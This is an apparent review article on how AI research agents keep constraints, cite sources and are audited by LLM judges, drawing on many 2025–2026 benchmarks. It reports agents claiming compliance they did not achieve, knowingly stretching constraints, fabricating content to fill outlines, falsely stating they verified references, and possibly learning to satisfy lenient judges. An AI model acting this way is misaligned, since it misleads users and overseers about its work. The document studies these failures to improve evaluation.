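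The formula covers only whether the agent's work passes the tests, which is less than "compliance" suggests. An agent could pass by producing files that meet the criteria without doing the work properly. The formula also omits the possibility that the agent keeps failing and the run stops without a report.

Huang and colleagues tested whether StateGate could find a hidden flaw during a security audit. It did, but three simpler set-ups didn't. One of those produced 25,232 files of readable code but analysed only 19, whereas StateGate produced 178 and analysed them all. StateGate took 66.5 minutes, compared with 34.7 for an agent with a single long prompt. This was only one task, and the researchers didn't remove StateGate's components one at a time, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

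### Asking the agent to restate its constraints

A retention test checks whether an agent can restate its constraints and whether it follows them. At intervals, the harness copies the conversation, asks the copy to list the constraints, and compares the answer with the register. It then checks whether the agent's recent actions complied. The harness questions a copy so that the question doesn't remind the agent of its constraints. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents that had broken a rule often corrected themselves when merely asked to double-check.

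Suppose the agent in the example cites a paper from 2017. If it couldn't restate the date range just before citing it, it had probably forgotten the range. If it restated the range correctly, it more likely overrode the range or misapplied it, perhaps by misreading the publication date.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, ran such a test on seven models. Each model wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, which had five to eight hard constraints apiece, while a scripted user asked for changes such as more novelty. Over six turns, the models restated the briefs with 97.3% accuracy, but many of their proposals departed from the briefs.

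Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" if the model restates the constraints with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal scores below 4 out of 4 for following them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of such runs ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Of the proposals that Opus scored below 4, 91% got a 3, which means they stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it.

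An agent that fails to restate a constraint hasn't necessarily forgotten it. Gemini 3.1 Pro restated the constraints with 81.2% accuracy, but an output limit had cut off most of its answers. When Kruthof raised the limit, accuracy rose to 100%. An agent may also omit a constraint from its list and still comply with it because the search tool enforces it.

A correct restatement also doesn't prove that the agent was considering the constraint when it broke it. In Kruthof's experiment the models could copy the brief, which was still in the context, and the context never filled more than 6.3% of the window. The question also draws the model's attention to constraints it may not have considered while writing the proposal. Asking the models to revisit the brief after the second and fourth turns reduced the rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed it for Llama.

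An agent's own checklist is a poor substitute for an outside test. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a judge found that a model had stretched or broken a constraint. In their final checklists, the models included 229 of these constraints, marked 223 as satisfied and flagged none.

Outside judges make mistakes too. Human raters found violations in 30 of 109 proposals. If a score of 2 or lower counts as flagging a violation, the language-model judges caught only five of those 30 and wrongly flagged two of the other 79.

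### Benchmarks of instruction-following in long runs

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Runs averaged about 30 tool calls. Programs checked 824 criteria, including 232 that tested whether the agent had done something forbidden. In one task, the agent had to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already contained 283 events. The final calendar had to contain exactly 286 events, so adding an unrequested one would also cause a failure.

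The best of 30 model configurations, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. Allowing one failed criterion roughly doubled the leading scores. Some agents performed a required check and then acted against its result, and others said they had complied when they hadn't. A register should therefore block the next step when a check fails, instead of only recording that the agent performed the check.

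*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in conversations. Accuracy in following a single constraint fell by more than 11% as conversations grew longer, and accuracy in following several at once fell by more than 40%. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a user who told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product that cost more than $50. Eight turns later, the model recommended headphones for $349. A program that compared the price with the $50 limit would have caught this.

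These benchmarks don't measure how often constraints lapse in research runs, where an agent may read hundreds of pages and has to judge the quality of its sources.

### Vague, conflicting and changing constraints

Code can't test every constraint, even when they are all written to be checkable. Kruthof wrote all 234 of his constraints so that a reader could check them in the proposal, but his programs covered only 104. The programs agreed with a language-model judge 96.3% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because both marked nearly everything as satisfied. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16.

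Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that rewarding models during training for meeting easily checked constraints can pull them away from the main task. A research agent trained that way might meet the word limit by cutting caveats that its conclusion needs.

The user could make "prefer independent studies" easier to test by agreeing to a rule such as "use a developer's own study only if no independent study covers the same point". The judge would still have to decide what counts as the same point.

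Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the only independent studies date from before 2020. The date range is a firm limit and independence is a preference, so the agent should keep to the range and explain what that excludes. If both were firm, it couldn't satisfy both. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that admit such a conflict from those that silently change the request or pretend to have met it. A register that records which constraints are firm and who may relax them can help an agent admit the conflict.

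When a user changes a constraint midway, the register has to replace the old version. Wang and colleagues describe an extractor that adds new constraints and removes duplicates, but they describe no step for deleting outdated ones. If the user extended the date range back to 2018, the register could contain both ranges. It should record which entry replaces which, and the agent should reconsider papers it rejected under the old limit. The harness must also verify who made the change, since agents in HANDBOOK.md sometimes let an unauthorised request override the handbook.

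*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian et al., 2026) studied constraints that emerge midway through household planning tasks. Listing all the known constraints at every turn typically raised the share of plans that met them by 5% to 15%. But accuracy, which also required a safe and workable plan, rose by less than 3% for three of the four models. When models instead received feedback on other flaws in a plan, their revisions often broke constraints that the earlier version had met. The share of plans meeting all constraints fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two proprietary ones. An agent that fixes the date range may also drop the results for *k* = 5, so a harness should rerun every check in the register after each substantial revision.

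## How conclusions that cannot be checked enter the report

A report on the four-day week can answer the right question, respect every constraint and still contain a conclusion that nobody can check. Some of these conclusions are true and some are false, but the reader cannot tell which. They arise in four different situations, which can look identical on the page because each can produce a confidently worded sentence followed by a citation.

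In the simplest case, no source supports the claim. The agent writes that most firms kept the shorter week after their trial ended, but the page it cites covers only the trials, and nothing else it retrieved covers what happened afterwards.

The agent can also cite the wrong source when it has the right one. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

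Some claims can only be derived by combining several sources. Suppose one document shows that 30 people left a company in 2022 and 18 in 2024, and another shows that it employed 200 people in 2022 and 150 in 2024. The agent divides leavers by staff, gets 15% and 12%, and writes that turnover fell by a fifth, citing both documents. The claim is right, but neither document contains it and the report doesn't show the division. A reader who opened only the first document would think that turnover had fallen by 40%. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) describes test tasks in which an agent must work out a figure from numbers scattered across separate reports.

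Finally, an agent may cite real evidence correctly but not record why it interpreted that evidence as it did. Suppose turnover was lower in a British trial of the four-day week and unchanged in a Spanish one, and the agent concludes in its report that the four-day week reduces turnover. A reader cannot tell whether the agent had a good reason to prefer the British trial. Rasheed and colleagues make this complaint about The AI Scientist's efficiency experiment, where there is no explanation in the manuscript or the logs for why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency.

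| Situation | Is it an error? | Could the claim be true? | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source supports the claim | Yes, if the report presents it as sourced | Yes, for instance if the model learned it in training | A new search |
| The agent cites the wrong source but retrieved a right one | Yes, in the citation | Yes, and the evidence is at hand | The other sources the agent retrieved |
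| Several sources support it only jointly | Only if the unstated step is wrong | Yes | The calculation or argument |
| Nothing records why the agent read the evidence that way | Not necessarily | Yes | The reason, and the evidence against |

Someone with the trajectory can correct a misplaced citation and often redo a missing calculation, but the trajectory may contain no reason for preferring the British trial.

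### Answers from memory that receive a citation

A language model can answer many questions from its training data without searching. If it produces an answer this way and then searches for a page to cite, the citation looks the same as it would if the answer had come from the page.

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of recent facts, measured how much search agents rely on memory. The study first took all tools away from six models and tested them on four existing benchmarks, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without searching.

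Fan and colleagues then gave six models a search tool for a fixed library of documents, from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. All six did worse than they had without tools. The average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and lose direction when they find no confirmation.

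They also say that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. That may be right for a quiz, but in a research report it would produce claims that readers can't check. The scores don't show whether an agent dropped a correct guess for lack of evidence or was misled by similar-looking documents. The prompts may also explain part of the fall, because the one used without tools told models to commit to their best guess, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation.

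The trajectories provide more direct evidence. The researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In every model, more than half of the queries drew on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time across the four models they examined.

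Both measures are rough. If an agent reads about a trial in Leeds, infers that a local newspaper probably covered it and searches for the newspaper, its query would probably count as coming from its own reasoning, even though this is good research. An agent might also return to a document after more than three rounds. Even so, the low rates of use suggest that agents often fail to recognise the best evidence they have found.

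Fan and colleagues scored short answers, not citations. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models add citations to answers they give from memory. They chose questions where the model's answer was a detail, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced that detail with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false detail, and its memory if it repeated the original.

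Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory, depending on the model. The four larger models gave a citation for 89% to 100% of these answers, about the same as for answers taken from the passages. All of their citations for answers from memory were wrong, because the passages no longer contained the date the model gave.

The models were small and received a single set of passages, so the rates don't apply to research agents. The rates also depend on how implausible the false date was. The largest Qwen model relied on memory in 8.5% of cases when the researchers moved the date by two to five years, but in 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century. In ordinary use, memory and source usually agree, so the citation supports the answer and nobody can tell from the report which of the two produced it.

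A study showing that turnover fell is evidence of the fall however the agent arrived at its answer, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim the agent didn't derive from it. But the reader learns less from the study if the agent began with the answer and looked for support, because the agent may have passed over studies that found the opposite.

Rewarding agents for correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Khan and Bhuyan's test, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the set of questions. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better, and one of them did slightly worse. The study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more. The test is somewhat artificial,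 because the altered passage contained a fragment of the answer and the agents were given five passages instead of searching for them. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* mentions a Peking University benchmark with a similar result, in which leading models often answered questions about documents correctly but cited the wrong source.

### Lost qualifiers and merged disagreements

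An agent can also lose the evidence for a claim between reading a source and writing the report, when it records a number in a short note but leaves out the conditions under which the number holds.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a report that Google's agent wrote on the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which urban trains draw electric current. The agent assumed that each train needs new strips about six times a year, or once every 100,000 kilometres. It took this figure from a 2017 industry report about high-speed railways. It also cited a 2023 paper on the wear of contact strips on a metro line in Guangzhou, but didn't use it for the estimate.

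A note that read "replace every 100,000 km" and left out "on high-speed lines" would lead to this error, though the researchers don't show that a note caused it. The figure and the source are both real, so a reader has to open the source to find that it concerns a different kind of train. Rasheed and colleagues report a similar fault in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

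Errors can also enter when one agent hands notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system whose writer draws on a plan, several one-page notes from researcher subagents, and a list of web addresses that the subagents verified. Each researcher numbers its references separately, so reference 3 is a different source in each note. The paper's guidelines warn human annotators not to mix them up. If the writer mixes them up, it will cite a real source for an unrelated claim. The plan usually has no citations, so any statement the writer takes from it has no source attached.

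When sources conflict, the writer may merge them into a statement that neither supports. Suppose turnover fell by 10% in a study of offices but rose by 4% in a study of care homes. If the writer reports that the shorter week "modestly reduces turnover" and cites both, the reader can't see that the studies disagree, or that the effect may depend on the kind of work. The writer may also leave out one side. Rasheed and colleagues cite DeepTRACE, an evaluation in which research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debated questions.

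### Pressure to fill the outline

Agents often outline a report before they have any evidence. If the research for a chapter fails, the agent can remove the chapter, say that it found nothing, or write something anyway.

Zhang and colleagues describe how Perplexity's agent was asked to review twenty years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using statistics from bibliographic databases. It planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, but then could not access the databases. It kept the plan and filled each section from memory. The finished review had the requested form but lacked the data the user wanted it to be based on.

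The case comes from FINDER, a benchmark that researchers at the electronics company OPPO published in December 2025. It has 100 research tasks, each with three to five checklist items for judging the report, for a total of 419 items. The researchers also used about 1,000 reports by various agents to develop DEFT, a classification of 14 types of failure. Five language models first labelled the failures in their own words. The researchers merged these labels into 51 concepts, which human experts and models then grouped into the 14 types. These types fall under reasoning, retrieval and generation.

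Generation failures, which arise mainly during writing, were the largest group, with 38.76% of all failures. Retrieval accounted for 33.10% and reasoning for 28.14%.

| Generation failure | Meaning | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic content fabrication | Invented methods, data or cases that look scholarly | 18.95% |
| Content specification deviation | Style, tone or format that doesn't suit the task | 10.73% |
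| Deficient analytical rigor | Vague or unverified conclusions stated too confidently | 4.31% |
| Redundant content piling | Repetition that makes the report look thorough | 2.51% |
| Structural organization dysfunction | Fragmented structure | 2.26% |

These are shares of failures, so they don't mean that 19% of reports, or of claims, were fabricated. The study's scores give a better idea of how common generation failures were. Zhang and colleagues convert the number of errors into a score with this formula:

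*S* = |*D*| cos( (*E* / |*D*|) × π/2 )

|*D*| is the number of tasks, 100, and *E* is the number of errors in a group. Solving for *E* gives 29 generation errors for Google's agent, 71 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and 87 for Kimi K2. MiroFlow, an open framework, had 90 when working in English, yet it met 72.19% of the checklist items, more than any other system. Google's agent met 63.01%. An agent can evidently meet most of a checklist and still write a poor report, though these error counts include formatting faults as well as invented content.

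FINDER's tasks create some of the pressure to fabricate. One began as a single question about how people's need for closure affects their acceptance of misinformation. FINDER's version asks for a paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. Other tasks ask for interviews with experts or users. An agent that can only search the web can't interview anyone, so it must leave the interviews out or make them up. Agents might fabricate less when users make fewer demands.

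The fabrication label also covers claims that are hard to confirm. In an essay on investors, Kimi K2 wrote that the Chinese investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year between 2003 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues call the figure likely fabricated because such data are generally not public. The lack of public data is a good reason not to trust the claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

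In another example, the label was wrong. A language model wrote an analysis of each report's failures before labelling the report, and the paper prints one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, Gemini says that an agent invented "Obsidian Bases", a database feature of the note-taking app Obsidian, and that no such core plugin exists. But Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) lists Bases as a new core plugin in a May 2025 beta, and Obsidian released it publicly on 18 August, four months before the paper appeared. Gemini also describes July 2025 as the future, so it was probably relying on outdated knowledge.

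One mistake doesn't show how many of the other labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with labels from human experts on reports from two agents. For generation failures, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.90 and 0.92. But people and models can agree that a claim looks invented without either looking it up.

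### Whether similarity search makes false citations unavoidable

Rasheed and colleagues trace false citations to the way agents find sources. Many retrieval systems turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank passages by how closely their embeddings match that of the query. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* and *b* are the two embeddings, *a* · *b* is their dot product, and ‖*a*‖ and ‖*b*‖ are their lengths. Swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change the result, but swapping two statements can change whether the first supports the second. For example, "every trial found lower turnover" supports "the British trial found lower turnover", but the second statement doesn't support the first.

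Cosine similarity also distinguishes poorly between support and contradiction. "The four-day week reduces turnover" and "the four-day week does not reduce turnover" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings will often be close. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that false attribution is built into such systems, and that neither larger models nor better training can remove it.

They are right that similarity doesn't measure support, but their conclusion doesn't follow. Similarity determines which passages the model receives. The model then reads those passages, including any "not", and decides what to write and cite. Rasheed and colleagues say that opposing findings get averaged in the embedding space, but a search that finds two conflicting passages returns both texts, not an average. Zhang and colleagues divided the work this way when they built DEFT. Software picked out pairs of labels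 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, and a language model read each pair and decided whether to merge it.

The experiments on citations also count against the argument. Abbas and colleagues mainly used embedding-based retrieval. When their four larger models took an answer from the passages and cited something, the cited passage contained the stated value 85.7% to 99.5% of the time. A passage can contain the right date without supporting the whole claim, but rates this high would be surprising if the retrieval method made false citations unavoidable.

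Khan and Bhuyan, however, used BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, without embeddings. Their models still moved citations to the wrong passage. BM25 can't determine whether a passage supports a claim either, so Rasheed and colleagues could extend their argument to any method that ranks texts by topic, but they would still have to explain why models so often cite correctly.

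When no source supports a claim, a similarity search still returns passages on the same subject, which gives the agent something plausible to cite. This fits the finding in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) that agents' links usually work and lead to relevant pages, while factual accuracy is weaker and declines as agents search more. But a search that matches only the subject can also return evidence against the claim. An agent that searches for proof that the four-day week reduces turnover will probably receive some studies that found no reduction, and can correct itself if it reads them.

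### Whether written reasoning repairs the record

Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs record what an agent ran and what it found, but not how the model interpreted it, since that happens inside the model. It might help to have the agent write down its reasoning, as many current models already do before they answer. But this text shows how the model interpreted its sources only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

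A model can choose the correct option and still give reasoning that undermines it, as in an example from *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). After further training, the model based its reasoning explicitly on the fact it had been given. Across the paper's examples, the gains came mainly from better agreement between reasoning and answer, and from fewer justifications invented after the answer was chosen.

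The paper measured faithfulness in two ways, one based on the text in the model's context and one on the model's parameters. The examples that improved most were mostly different for the two measures. Training can therefore make written reasoning fit the answer better without necessarily making it a more accurate account of how the model reached it.

The evidence on search agents is thinner. Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study, VERITAS, which found that the written reasoning of two such agents didn't always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. An agent's account of its own procedure can also be false. In one FINDER task, an agent listed 24 references on AI-assisted psychotherapy and stated that it had cross-verified them all. Some of the links didn't work, and others led to reviews and commentaries, which the user had excluded.

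Sometimes, though, a model reports that its source conflicts with what it remembers, which lets the reader look up the disputed fact. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model in the experiment with altered dates gave the false date, added the date it remembered and said that the source seemed wrong. The smaller Qwen models did this only once in total.

Written reasoning is most useful when the reader can check it without trusting the agent. If the report shows that 30 of 200 staff left in one year and 18 of 150 in another, the reader can calculate both turnover rates without knowing how the model reached its answer. But if the agent writes "I gave more weight to the British trial because it was larger", the reader can check the sizes of the trials but not whether size was the real reason. The agent might have found another reason to favour the British trial if the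 Spanish one had been larger.

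## Checking a report's claims against its sources

Suppose a report on the four-day week says, "Turnover fell by a fifth after the change, and small firms gained most," and cites one study. To check the sentence, an auditor splits it into separate claims, finds the relevant passage in the study and decides whether the passage entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. If the study doesn't support a claim, the auditor searches the other documents the agent retrieved, since the agent may have had the evidence and cited the wrong one. The auditor then labels each claim, for example as "supported" or "contradicted". Reports can contain more than a hundred claims, so researchers usually give the work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output.

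An auditor can check a claim's factuality, meaning whether it is true, and its attribution, meaning whether its citation supports it. These terms come from *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do science. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, describes a report that put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirm the figure, so the claim passes on factuality, but it fails on attribution because the researchers couldn't find the cited page, even in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They conclude that the page never existed, which is likely but not certain, because the archive doesn't hold every page.

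### Splitting the report into claims

An extractor that rewrites claims may also correct them. If a report says that turnover "fell from 12% to 15%", the extractor may change "fell" to "rose", and the judge would then approve a claim that the report never made. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells its extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it is implausible or contradictory.

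A sentence copied from the report can be ambiguous on its own. A judge that sees only "The effect was larger in small firms" can't tell which effect is meant, and could match the sentence with almost any study. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose the connection between two facts. "Turnover fell because staff were less tired" asserts that turnover fell, that staff were less tired, and that the second caused the first. If the extractor outputs only the first two claims, the sources may support both without supporting the causal link. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding a plausible cause to an event can make a summary unsupported even when every name in it is correct.

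The extractor in *Decomposed Entailment* also stops at ten claims, which suits short answers but not reports. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited commercial search engines and research agents and counted an average of 141.6 statements per report from GPT-5's deep research mode. A limit of ten would leave more than 90% of the statements in such a report unchecked.

### Finding the cited passage

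Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, yet *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, reports that existing checkers typically skip sentences without a citation marker. *DEER* adds a step that looks for the source in earlier sentences and sections. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* likewise direct annotators to the surrounding text and any reference list. Using this context recovers many claims, but it can also assign a source that the writer didn't mean to cite.

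Uncited claims can change a report's score dramatically. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which studies how agents revise reports, calculates both of these:

citation faithfulness = supported claims with a link / all claims with a link

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

If a report makes 100 claims, links 40 of them to a source, and the sources support 36, its faithfulness is 90% (36 of the 40 cited claims) and its groundedness is 36% (36 of all 100 claims). An agent that cites only its safest claims can therefore score high on faithfulness even when most of its report is unsupported.

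The checker also has to obtain the source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a tool that extracts text from web pages, and it failed on about 15% of addresses because of paywalls or missing pages. They excluded those sources from the calculations that needed the full text. That is reasonable for paywalls, but an invented link also leads to a missing page, so the exclusion may hide some of the worst citations.

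Some checkers don't read the whole source even when they can. To save money, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* has a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarise each page before the judge sees it. If the summary omits that a finding comes from only one company, a claim about all companies may look supported. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an agent that runs experiments, has its judge check whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim. The abstract of a turnover study may give the average effect but not the results for small firms, which appear only in the body, so a correct claim about small firms would fail.

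### Deciding whether the passage supports the claim

The judge then compares the claim with the passage. *CompareDR* (2026), which compares research reports, instructs its judge to preserve every condition, date, denominator and qualification. The judge marks a claim "partial" if the passage supports only half of it. A page that the checker failed to retrieve doesn't count as a contradiction, and neither does a result obtained under different conditions. For example, a rise in staff turnover at care homes wouldn't refute a claim that turnover fell in offices.

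Small differences between a claim and its source are easy to miss. In another case from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an agent wrote that Britain's competition regulator had closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. The government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. The company, investigation and outcome all match, so a judge that only compared topics would approve the citation. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* warns that automated evaluators may accept two similar sentences as matching even when their dates differ.

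Judges make such errors fairly often. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports that on AttributionBench, a 2024 test of this decision, even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but when Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5, with human annotators on 100 decisions, the correlation was only 0.62. If the judge and the annotators each approved half the pairs, they agreed on 81% of them.

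Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, on good and bad citations alike. If 90% of a report's citations are good, the judge will score it at

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If a judge correctly classifies 80% of good citations and 80% of bad ones, it will score a report with 90% good citations at 74% and a report with 60% good citations at 56%. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. In the better report, the judge will flag 26 of every 100 citations, and only eight of those will be bad. Such a judge can still rank systems that differ a lot, but its flags would be a poor guide to which sentences a reader should distrust.

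Using several models as judges shows how much they disagree. *YouRA* (2026), which describes another experimental research agent, had four models look for invented citations, methods and results in generated papers. It reports how many cases at least one judge flagged and how many all four flagged. Most systems had a high count of cases flagged by at least one judge, and the paper declines to rank systems by these figures.

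Judges' errors can also affect how agents are trained. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compares models as judges of deep research citations and notes that reinforcement learning increasingly relies on LLM judges. An agent trained with a lenient judge could learn to write citations that the judge accepts but that don't support the agent's claims.

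Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In a controlled study for *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from research reports without assistance. They were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew. *DeepFact* therefore allows its benchmark's labels to be revised, so that a correct checker isn't permanently penalized for disagreeing with a wrong human label.

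### When several sources support a claim together

The turnover example from the previous section is harder to check. The claim that turnover fell by a fifth depends on the number of leavers in one document and the number of staff in another, so a judge that reads one document at a time will reject both citations.

*DeepTRACE* judges sources this way. It builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support matrix *F*, a cell is 1 if the judge finds that the source supports the statement. Two scores follow:

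citation accuracy = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*C*

citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*F*

The symbol ⊙ multiplies cells in the same position, so the numerator counts the citations the judge accepted. The paper's illustration has seven citations, four of them correct, and ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. Accuracy is therefore 4/7 (57%), and thoroughness is 4/10 (40%).

The turnover claim would have two 1s in *C* and two 0s in *F*. *DeepTRACE* would count it as two wrong citations and one unsupported statement, although it is correct and cites the right documents. An agent that combines evidence would therefore score worse than one that copies a fact from each source, and the penalty would depend on how much the agent combined.

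When a sentence cites several sources, a checker can give the judge all of them at once. For a sentence with two clauses and two sources, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* suggests testing whether the sources together support both clauses and whether each source contributes something. Without the second requirement, an agent could pass by citing everything it had retrieved.

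The judge must also avoid filling gaps in the evidence. *CompareDR* lets sources jointly support a claim but forbids the judge to infer missing premises. For example, a report might calculate staff turnover by dividing the number of leavers in one document by the number of staff in another. This requires only arithmetic, but the rate is wrong if the staff list includes contractors and the list of leavers doesn't. The claim depends on the unstated premise that both documents count the same people, which a judge may assume without evidence.

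*Thomson* (2026) checks a claim a second time if the evidence in its paragraph neither supports nor contradicts it. The judge receives the claims it has already verified and decides whether any of them entail the remaining one. This can help when a concluding sentence restates an earlier finding. It would help with turnover only if the report stated the two rates or the underlying counts and the judge considered them together.

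Alternatively, the agent can avoid joint claims. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), an entry in a retrieval evaluation, extracts facts of at most 22 words each from the evidence, then turns each fact into one sentence. The sentence may use only the citations attached to that fact, and the model may not merge facts. This makes a misplaced citation less likely. But the agent couldn't report that turnover had fallen by a fifth unless a source had already said so, and a user who asks whether the four-day week reduces turnover wants the evidence combined.

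### Searching the agent's other documents

When the cited page doesn't support a claim, the other documents the agent retrieved can show whether only the citation is wrong. In *CompareDR*, the judge gives one verdict on the citation, using only the cited sources, and another on the fact, using all the available evidence. Support from another source doesn't change the verdict on the citation, because the report would still send the reader to the wrong page.

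This search requires many comparisons. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 141.6 statements and 18.3 sources, or about 2,600 statement-source pairs per report. Across the 303 questions in *DeepTRACE*, that is roughly 785,000 pairs for one system. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report running on the order of 80,000 support evaluations for the whole study. Either the judge handled many statements at a time, or it skipped most pairs, or the 80,000 figure is wrong. If it skipped pairs, some statements that the paper counts as unsupported may be supported by a source the judge didn't check them against.

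If the search finds nothing, the checker still has to label the claim. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on finance requests, calls a claim hallucinated only if nothing in the record of the run supports it and outside evidence refutes it. It counts unresolved claims separately, so true claims that the checker failed to confirm aren't labelled hallucinated. But the supposed return on a private family fund, which nobody can look up, would also count as unresolved, so a low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a reader can check the report.

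### Checking numbers from an agent's own experiments

An agent that runs experiments creates its own evidence, so the checker has to search logs instead of web pages. In *ScientistOne*, the writing component tags each claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experimental log, or marks it "unsourced". A program then looks for the number in each numerical claim within three lines of the cited line, treating 15% and 0.15 as equal. The program also compares the wording of claims about methods with the log, and drops unsourced claims.

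A number in a report can match one in its source and still be wrong, because the source number measures something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers by AI research agents and found standard deviations reported as means, baseline results credited to the proposed model, and single-run results presented as averages over several runs. A few numbers matched only an unrelated line, such as a timer. The paper estimates that wrong sources account for 81% of cases. This is apparently a share of the failed claims rather than of all numbers, since most of the numbers were traceable. The agents had usually run the experiments but lost track of what each number meant.

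A search like *ScientistOne*'s could miss some of these errors. Programs often print a mean and its standard deviation side by side, so an agent that reported the standard deviation as the mean would still cite the right line. To catch this error, the checker would also have to check the number's label.

People find this difficult too. Two annotators for *Beyond fabrication* agreed on 93.8% of 48 claims. But when one of them relabelled 20 claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same. Every change was to "wrong source", so annotators may miss some misattributed claims the first time they check.

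### How accurate the citations are

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts to public systems. Their results are from 27 August 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
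| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%. The abstract gives a range of 40% to 80%, which fits the lower figure. If the table is right, the range for the deep research modes starts at 50%.

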